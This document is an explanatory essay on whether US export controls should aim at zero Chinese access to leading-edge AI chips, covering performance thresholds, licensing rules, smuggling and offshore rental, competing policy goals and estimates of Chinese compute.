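# Should US export controls on leading-edge chips aim at zero Chinese access?

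## The controlled chips and the routes by which Chinese firms reach them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia, and AI developers use them to build and run systems such as chatbots. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, gave a military reason for the restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), citing China's efforts to modernise its armed forces with civilian technology. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the news agency AFP that Chinese vendors still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

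Some American policymakers want Chinese firms to have zero access to leading-edge American chips, whether by buying, renting or smuggling them. Others would accept some access in return for sales revenue or to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products.

### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of building or using one is multiplying numbers and adding the results. Nvidia first designed its graphics processing units, or GPUs, to draw three-dimensional images. They suit AI because both tasks require a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. The industry calls this computing power "compute".

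Training is the stage in which a developer builds a model. The developer runs text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No single chip could finish the job in a useful time, so the developer splits it among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. In *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs describes the usual arrangement as a dense cluster of chips with fast connections, which keep the parameters in step across thousands of GPUs. A thousand chips in one hall are therefore far more useful for training than the same thousand scattered among a hundred small offices.

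Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes much less computation per request than training, but the requests keep coming, so it can still require many chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, held talks about renting clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips in Europe just for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The chip must also read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text it produces, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic.

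### How the chips compare

US rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Multiplications and additions count as separate operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024, does just under 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832.

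Since late 2023, the strictest category of control has covered every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). It also covers chips with a TPP of only 1,600 if their "performance density", roughly TPP per square millimetre of silicon, reaches 5.92. The density test is meant to stop manufacturers from selling many small chips that together do the work of a banned one. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and almost ten times the 1,600 threshold. For this debate, a leading-edge chip is an AI processor powerful enough to fall under these controls.

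The TPP figures in the table come from an analysis in the National Law Review (2026), except the H20's. That figure is calculated from an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk that the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power.

| Nvidia chip | Generation | TPP | Relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, reduced for China | about 2,400 | 0.15 |
| H100 | Hopper | 15,832 | 1 |
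| H200 | Hopper, with more memory | 15,832 | 1 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| B300 | Blackwell | 54,000 | 3.4 |

Nvidia built the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits and sold it in China until April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on that chip too. The H100 and H200 contain the same processor but differ in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked, very fast memory that sits beside the processor. The H100 has five stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced type, which makes the H200 better at inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress. The report puts the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20, though ChinaTalk's figure of 15 per cent implies closer to seven. The Institute for Progress also points out that Hopper chips still power some of the largest AI data centres in America.

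Nvidia's Blackwell chips are the generation after Hopper, and Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Blackwell's B300 alone makes up most of the computing capacity that Nvidia sells, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia packs Blackwell chips into racks of 72 that work almost as one machine. Washington bars Blackwell and Rubin from China but has opened a conditional path for the H200.

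Chinese firms own and rent a mixture of these chips, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which makes a thousand B200s equal to about 2,300 H100s and a thousand H20s equal to about 150. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies the same conversion to the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China probably bought and gets about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

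The unit can understate a chip's value for running models, which ChinaTalk illustrates with the same chip. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, so it is arguably better than an H100 for running models, even though it counts as less than a sixth of one. TPP also ignores memory. It measures only arithmetic, so the H100 and H200 have identical scores. Both measures are more useful for questions about training than about how many users a Chinese company can serve. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

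### How the licence system works

An export control is usually a licence requirement. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and anyone who wants to send one to a restricted country or customer must first get the government's permission. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so it still covers a chip after the first sale.

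US export controls also reach goods that never pass through the United States. The manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and under its foreign direct product rules the US government claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Foreign companies have reason to take that claim seriously, since the German firm Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty for sending foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

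A licence requirement is not quite a ban, because officials can approve applications. Its practical effect depends on the review policy they apply. Applicants should expect refusal under a presumption of denial and approval under a presumption of approval, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each application. The review policy for H200 exports to China changed in January 2026, but the chip still needs a licence.

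A Beijing company could have avoided the controls by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and ordering chips from there. BIS closed that gap with the second round of controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply leading-edge chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials presume that applications will be denied. In May 2026 the bureau issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to confirm that this headquarters rule had survived later changes, which some exporters had evidently doubted.

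The headquarters rule depends on who the customer is, so it did not cover a Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips for its own data centre. Until November 2026, no enforced rule required a licence for the shipment simply because it was going to Malaysia.

### Four sources of compute

Chinese firms can currently buy H200s legally under licence, or weaker products that need no licence. They bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though these are mostly useful for simpler tasks such as processing a user's prompt before the model answers.

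A Chinese firm can rent chips abroad. A non-Chinese operator buys the chips, houses them in a third country and sells time on them over a network. Tencent, the Chinese owner of the messaging service WeChat, has a deal with the American firm Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia.

Smuggling is a third source of chips. Research by the American monitoring group C4ADS, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, found that smugglers divert chips through shell companies, Southeast Asian resellers or the purchasing contracts of Chinese universities. The quantities are uncertain, but the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025.

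Finally, a firm can use chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese companies. Some of these chips are made outside China. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's B200, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*.

The last source is less separate from the American system than it looks. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make two million of the silicon pieces for its Ascend processors, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the deception.

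Chinese firms can also switch from one source to another. Tom's Hardware reported that when Nvidia cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, Chinese groups chose leasing over smuggling and other options. A limit on one route will therefore look more effective than it is if nobody counts the other three. New rules also don't affect the chips that Chinese firms have already stockpiled. People cited by Jacobs say that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek gathered a large pool of Nvidia chips before the most recent bans and can still do full-scale training inside China.

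### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and items bound for Chinese supercomputers. In October 2023 it reset the performance thresholds, introduced the headquarters rule and extended licensing to more countries from which chips might reach China. In January 2025 it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but it kept the older controls on China and on Chinese-headquartered firms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would let approved Chinese customers have the H200. A BIS rule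 in the Federal Register (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000. On 19 November 2026 BIS brought into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the remote access rule, which covers rented computing power and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

In January 2026 Washington made it easier for a company in Shenzhen to buy an H200, but that November it made it harder for the same company to rent a B300 in Malaysia.

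### Shipment and use

Both moves concern "access", which can mean possessing a chip or using one that someone else possesses. For most of the period since 2022, the enforced rules dealt with possession. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because it sends the user no commodity, software or technology. Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that Nvidia chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

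The 2023 controls applied to chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, and one could argue that a data centre built to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, holds its chips "for" ByteDance. But the National Law Review observes that the text did not expressly say so, and the industry largely acted as if renting were lawful. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already applied wherever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute.

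Shipments of leading-edge chips to China could fall to zero while Chinese use of them kept rising, because Chinese firms can also rent them. Whether a ban on deliveries is enough depends on what it is meant to prevent. A firm that owns its chips keeps them when the rules change and can put them in a laboratory that no foreigner will inspect. A firm that rents them can lose the service when the contract ends, and the operator may be able to find out who the customer is. If the concern is the models Chinese firms can train, though, renting is nearly as bad as buying, because a renter can train the same model on the same hardware while the lease lasts.

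The remote access rule still works by licensing the movement of chips, and a chip that Nvidia delivers to a data centre in the United States has not been exported. The National Law Review therefore interprets the rule's text as not covering a Chinese company that rents computing power in the United States.

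## Choosing the goal: no access, a lasting lead, or continued dependence

"Zero access" can mean three policies. The US government could refuse every new sale of a leading-edge chip to a Chinese firm, stop Chinese firms from renting such chips abroad, or try to ensure that no Chinese firm uses one.

Officials could end legal sales quickly, because BIS already decides on every H200 application and could reject them all. Ending rentals is harder, because somebody has to find out who a foreign operator's customers are and who owns those customers.

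Export controls could not end all Chinese use of advanced American chips for years, because Washington cannot recall the chips already in China. These include H20s that Nvidia sold there legally and chips that got in despite the ban. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites press reports that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. A Trump administration official thought they were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. A ban on new supply would stop this stock from growing, and the chips would fall further behind as American firms moved to faster ones, but Chinese firms could still train models on them in the meantime. A realistic zero-access policy would therefore aim to stop future sales and rentals, and as much smuggling as the authorities can prevent.

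How strict export controls should be depends on their purpose. Some American officials, companies and analysts want to keep chips from the Chinese military, others want to preserve a lead in AI, and others want to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### Keeping chips from the Chinese military

During the Cold War, the United States and its partners ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to deny cutting-edge military technology to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares CoCom with the current controls on China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the modern approach as a "high fence around a small yard", which meant blocking advanced technology with military relevance while allowing other trade.

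If the only aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, BIS could in principle allow sales to Alibaba and refuse them to weapons laboratories. Its conditions for H200 exports include customer screening of this kind.

Supporters of a wider ban reply that nobody can separate China's army from its private firms. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at the American AI company Anthropic, argues this in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view. Since those companies already sell cloud and cybersecurity services to the state, he expects them to sell it AI as well. The Select Committee makes a similar argument about "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of bringing civilian technology into the armed forces.

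Paul Triolo, an analyst who opposes a total ban, disputes this in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. Triolo, who also advises businesses as a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, writes that there is no evidence that a generative AI model has given any military a decisive new capability, or that DeepSeek works directly for the Chinese government. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

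Both could be right about DeepSeek, because the company publishes models that anyone, including the army, can download and use without its help. Checks on chip customers don't prevent this, because the army would need relatively few chips to run a downloaded model and could get them from Chinese manufacturers or smugglers. Chip controls can keep such a model from the army only by preventing or delaying its creation, which means restricting the civilian company that trains it. People who accept the military-civil fusion argument therefore end up arguing for a lead over all Chinese AI developers.

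### Preserving a lead in frontier AI

Anthropic says in its paper that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models (the most capable at any given time) if they act now. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China would not match that year's most important American models until 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic argues that more computing power produces better models and lets a laboratory run more experiments and discover more efficient methods. As AI systems do more of the research, the side with more chips should pull further ahead. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have still stayed close because they have talented researchers, use smuggled and rented American chips, and train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. It wants Washington to cut off their access to these chips and stop the distillation.

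Anthropic gives two main reasons for wanting the lead. The first is security. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The second reason is safety. Companies that are level with their rivals have an incentive to release models before testing them properly, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

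The paper recommends tighter controls and larger enforcement budgets to close off smuggling and offshore rental. These measures would reduce the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, but the paper does not call for zero Chinese computing power. Chhabra came closer to calling for zero sales in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying, "We don't think our hardware should be powering Chinese data centers". Chhabra (2025) also told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

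Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. It competes with Chinese laboratories for customers, and it has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also needs a lot of computing power, and the Select Committee argues that every H200 sold to China uses scarce memory and factory capacity that could serve American AI. But Anthropic gave up potential sales in September 2025, when it barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models.

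*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its position. Anthropic's paper is confident about a difficult forecast. It explains why a larger chip advantage should widen the lead, but it does not show how the estimate of 12 to 24 months was calculated.

The Select Committee wants much the same policy on rentals. The heading of its recommendation calls for prohibiting cloud access for Chinese entities, but the detailed proposal is for BIS to require a licence. On sales, the committee supports the SCALE Act, a bill that would let Chinese firms import advanced American chips only if China could already make an alternative at scale. The committee thinks China is far from that point, so sales of the best chips would be close to zero now but could rise as Chinese factories improved. Its report covers at length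 how Chinese firms get round the controls but includes very little on what the controls cost American exporters.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, want to sell China chips that are somewhat behind the best. Triolo summarises their argument as keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Most AI developers write their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Huang says nearly half of the world's AI developers are in China. If Chinese developers cannot get Nvidia chips, they have a reason to rewrite their code for Huawei's, which would give Huawei customers at home and a better product to sell abroad.

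Continued dependence requires some sales. The limit on what can be sold must also rise over time, because buyers will prefer American chips only if they are better than the Chinese alternatives, which keep improving. Triolo proposes that the definition of "advanced" move with the industry. He suggests setting the threshold at Rubin or at Feynman, the generation Nvidia plans for 2028. He also thinks BIS should stop spending effort on the smuggling of older chips, in which he includes the H200.

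Nvidia has an obvious interest because it sells the chips. Corporate opinion also changed only recently. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested that China should get leading American AI hardware, according to the online magazine Phenomenal World (2025). It attributes the later shift partly to technology executives who had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for markets abroad.

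Washington cannot achieve continued dependence alone, because Beijing can refuse the chips. Triolo writes that Chinese officials reacted badly to the talk of addiction and probably told firms not to buy the H20. In September 2026, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* described Beijing as avoiding the H200 to develop its own industry. The Select Committee quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better".

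People also disagree about how the United States should use China's dependence on its chips. In a 2025 article on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, distinguished three possible goals for international AI policy: control, promotion and leverage. The rule sought leverage by offering other countries chips in return for security standards. Leverage over China would require a believable threat to stop selling. The Select Committee wants to exploit China's dependence by cutting off supply now, while Chinese factories cannot fill the gap. Huang and Sacks would preserve the dependence for later. Their case is stronger if the dependence would disappear without continued sales, and weaker if Chinese firms will switch to other suppliers as soon as they can, whatever Washington lets them buy.

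### Whether superintelligence is near

Sullivan and the Yale law student Tal Feldman offer a way to decide between strict and loose controls in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the journal Foreign Affairs in January. They think people who argue about AI policy often disagree about the future without saying so, and they ask three questions:

- Will AI reach superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves, or will it be powerful but uneven and limited?
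- Will it be hard or easy for a rival to copy a breakthrough?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American advances and spread them cheaply?

Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls mainly in the four where China is racing.

| Superintelligence within reach? | Catching up | What Sullivan and Feldman conclude about export controls |
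|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Tighten them "to the limits of enforceability" |
| Yes | Easy | Nearly useless if China has its own competitive chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
| No | Hard | Still valuable, but they should not hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| No | Easy | Of less benefit, and harmful in some extreme cases |

Something like zero access is the goal in only one of the eight worlds, and even there the recommendation refers to what the government can enforce. Sullivan, who helped design the Biden administration's controls, is not neutral. He told The New York Times that Trump's approval of H200 sales was "nuts".

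The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026) used the same framework to defend Trump's decision. It argued that AI progress had plateaued and that nobody could see a clear path to superintelligence. If so, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market without securing a decisive advantage.

The conclusion does not follow from Sullivan and Feldman's framework, even if the premise is right. The Brookings commentary assumes that superintelligent AI would also be hard to copy, but the original article treats these as separate questions. If AI is limited but still hard to copy, Sullivan and Feldman want to keep export controls. The commentary would also need to show that Chinese firms can easily catch up without American chips. It offers some evidence of this, mainly the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba and a model that the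 Chinese company Zhipu built on domestic chips.

The premise has not held up. Two months after the commentary appeared, Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview, and Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors.

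Faster progress makes the two worlds with superintelligence more likely, but it does not show which of them we are in. That depends on how China keeps up. Controls can slow Chinese laboratories that rely on distillation and rented American chips, but they lose most of their effect if those laboratories can do the same work on Chinese chips. The answer also depends partly on American policy, as Sullivan and Feldman point out, since tighter controls make catching up harder. A supporter of strict limits can therefore argue that the limits create the conditions in which they make sense.

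### Friction as the standard

Chinese firms still rent and smuggle leading-edge chips, and critics of the controls take this as proof of failure. In spring 2026 the Asia Society, an American non-profit, published an essay rejecting that conclusion, in reply to Triolo and other advocates of looser controls. The essay argues that when Chinese companies have to use worse hardware or rent abroad, this is "direct evidence of the strategic friction the controls were meant to impose".

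The argument is reasonable up to a point. Many laws make an activity harder without ending it, and a control that makes computing power scarcer or more expensive can slow a competitor even if some chips still get through. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls the early restrictions weak but says they still limited China's computing power. As a sign of scarcity, the Asia Society essay reports that after releasing a new model in December 2025, Zhipu had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of their previous level because demand had overwhelmed its servers.

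But if every Chinese workaround counts as evidence that the controls are working, no amount of leakage could count against them. The claim is not testable because the essay does not specify how much extra cost or delay the controls should cause. The shortages also have more than one cause. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who testified to the Select Committee in April 2026, attributed them to limited capital as well as export controls.

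A Chinese company that rents B200s in Malaysia gets a much more powerful processor than the H200 that Washington might license for sale to it. The company may pay more, and it could lose access if the rules change, but the hardware will not hold its engineers back. A large firm such as ByteDance can bear the expense and the risk more easily than a start-up can. Renting is therefore probably easiest for some of the companies that American policymakers worry about most.

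How much friction matters also depends on the goal. Friction is a sensible standard for preserving a lead, because a delay of several months is a gain, but a poor one for keeping chips from the military if a small quantity is enough for its needs. If the goal is to keep Chinese developers dependent, offshore rental may even help, since they continue to write software for Nvidia's platform while the chips stay outside China.

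The Asia Society essay supports curbing the workarounds through the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to carry security mechanisms for detecting diversion. Anthropic also calls for closing the offshore rental loophole. They disagree about whether the rentals show that the controls are failing, but both call for tighter limits.

### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. She reports in an essay for ChinaTalk that none of them seemed to have a clear answer, and concludes that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". Amodei has written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". Sacks, though he supports selling older chips to China, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that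 "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

If the goal has no upper limit, tighter controls always serve it, whatever their drawbacks. To decide when to stop, officials would need to know what the lead is for. If its purpose is to repair software before a Chinese model can attack it, the lead has to last as long as the repairs take. Amodei's main purpose is to give companies time to make AI safe. He proposes "pacing", which means slowing the improvement of models so that safety research can keep up, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Together, these claims imply a lead of at least a year or two, which matches the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper.

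That calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories would continue at full speed while American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this assumption because Chinese companies learn from each new American model, both by distilling it and by copying methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held their models back for six months, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from during that time. A slowdown could then require a smaller lead than Amodei supposes, particularly if Chinese companies remain short of chips.

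Controls might also make a joint slowdown harder to agree on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published in November, calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that this combination was contradictory, and Sputnik reproduced his remarks in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). Both outlets belong to governments with an interest in weakening the controls, but independent writers have raised the same problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to overtake. According to the article,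 this outcome ends if the player behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. Anthropic argues instead that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

A very large lead could also provoke China. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Beijing might respond to an overwhelming American advantage by acting against Taiwan before it was too late. He adds that advocates rarely say which capabilities the lead should cover, even though the United States could have the best models while China had more AI in its factories. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a role-playing exercise in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become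 more likely. The ruling was one moderator's judgement and is weak evidence about what Beijing would do.

Beijing has already retaliated in a less drastic way. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems need. NDTV reported that Washington's main difficulty in September 2026 was holding China back without prompting it to restrict those supplies further.

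## Counting the American computing power that Chinese firms use

To set a limit on Chinese access and tell whether it works, Washington needs an estimate of how much computing power Chinese firms have now. Public estimates vary widely. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents for that year and 8.8 million for 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. It expected remote access to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million between those years. ChinaTalk's total in April 2026 was 2.8 million, while its November figures imply about 6 million.

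The chips China added during the year explain only part of the spread in estimates. Analysts also count different things and have to guess at unreported routes.

### Adding up the four routes

Aqib Zakaria's April estimate for ChinaTalk has a separate figure for each of the four sources of compute. He could be fairly precise about legal purchases, since the sellers are public companies that file accounts. He estimates that Chinese buyers have legally obtained about 460,000 H100-equivalents of American chips since 2020, nearly half of them in H20s. Using much the same method, he counted about 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips, more than three-quarters of them from Huawei.

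Nobody files accounts for smuggled or rented chips, so Zakaria estimated their number with a simulation. It gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, picks a random value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. For rentals, the unknowns included the size of the clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, the amount Chinese firms rent in American and European data centres, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The middle result was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

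A day later Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked in the opposite direction, starting from the tasks that Chinese users give to AI systems. Corvino calculated that answering all their requests would take about 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips that answer requests are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them, plus about 128,000 for training, for a total of roughly 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only a fifth of China's AI chips are working at any moment and multiplied by five to get 2.8 million.

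The two totals are almost identical, but the match is weak support for either. Corvino thought the share of chips at work could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The calculation makes 2.8 million plausible but doesn't rule out double that.

Another check on the rented figure is the number of chips available to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that offer no cloud services, and the compute set aside for American frontier laboratories. The remaining 9 million or so is an upper limit on what Chinese firms can be renting, but it is so far above every estimate that it hardly narrows the range of estimates.

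### Why the totals differ

Some analysts count only the chips inside China, while others include those that Chinese firms use elsewhere, and this choice changes how important each route looks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000, or 16 per cent of its total. Epoch AI seems to have left out rented chips, since its figures imply a total of about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million without rentals. Excluding rentals raises ChinaTalk's smuggled share to a quarter, which is closer to Epoch AI's third.

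The remaining difference comes from uncertainty about smuggling. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, but its 90 per cent range extends to 1.6 million. A single case can shift these estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

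Analysts also disagree about how to compare the computing power of different chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have between 21 and 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. The range is wide because Blackwell chips can work with 4-bit as well as 8-bit numbers, and they look much more powerful on the 4-bit measure. Chinese chips raise the same difficulty. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* equates one Blackwell to about three of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but to 4.5 to 5.1 chips from the newer 950 series.

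The H100-equivalent probably understates the capacity of rented chips in particular, because many of them are Blackwells. Epoch AI's inference index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model is working on a long task. A GB300, which combines the B300 with Nvidia's own central processor, has eight times the capacity of an H200 on that index. Its advantage in peak 8-bit operations is far smaller, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed. Even so, a Chinese company that rents Blackwells to serve its users gets more capacity than the H100-equivalent figure suggests.

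Chinese figures measure computing power in exaflops, each equal to a billion billion operations per second. AI computing power in China reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected almost the same amount for the whole of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Nobody can reliably convert these figures into H100s without knowing the numerical precision of the operations. The September figure equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or about 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit operations. Either result makes a total of 6 million hard to support, even after adding the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

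### Compute that can train a frontier model

A total also mixes chips that could train a leading model with chips that could not. ChinaTalk's November estimate separates them by counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. China has 52 AI computing centres with over 10,000 chips each, according to 24 Chasa, so size is not the only obstacle to training a leading model. Many of the chips in China are domestic, and Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text.

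ChinaTalk estimated in November that remote access made up roughly a fifth of all of China's compute but a third of the compute usable for frontier training. The rented compute equaled about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

In April ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third of the total. The estimated rented amount has since risen from 1.03 million to about 1.2 million, but its share has fallen to a fifth because the estimate of everything else more than doubled. If 1.2 million is a fifth, the total is about 6 million, compared with 2.8 million in April.

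The new figures also suggest that the April estimate of rentals was too high. Data centres with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Unless rentals elsewhere shrank, Chinese firms were renting only about half a million at the start of the year, below Zakaria's range.

ChinaTalk also changed its view of what the rented chips can do. In April Zakaria thought that delays in sending data over long distances would probably stop Chinese firms from using them for large-scale training. In the November estimate, rented clusters count among the best training hardware Chinese firms have. The later view is more convincing, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building, and an engineer in Hangzhou can start the job remotely.

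| Estimate | Total, in millions of H100-equivalents | Rented | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 36% |
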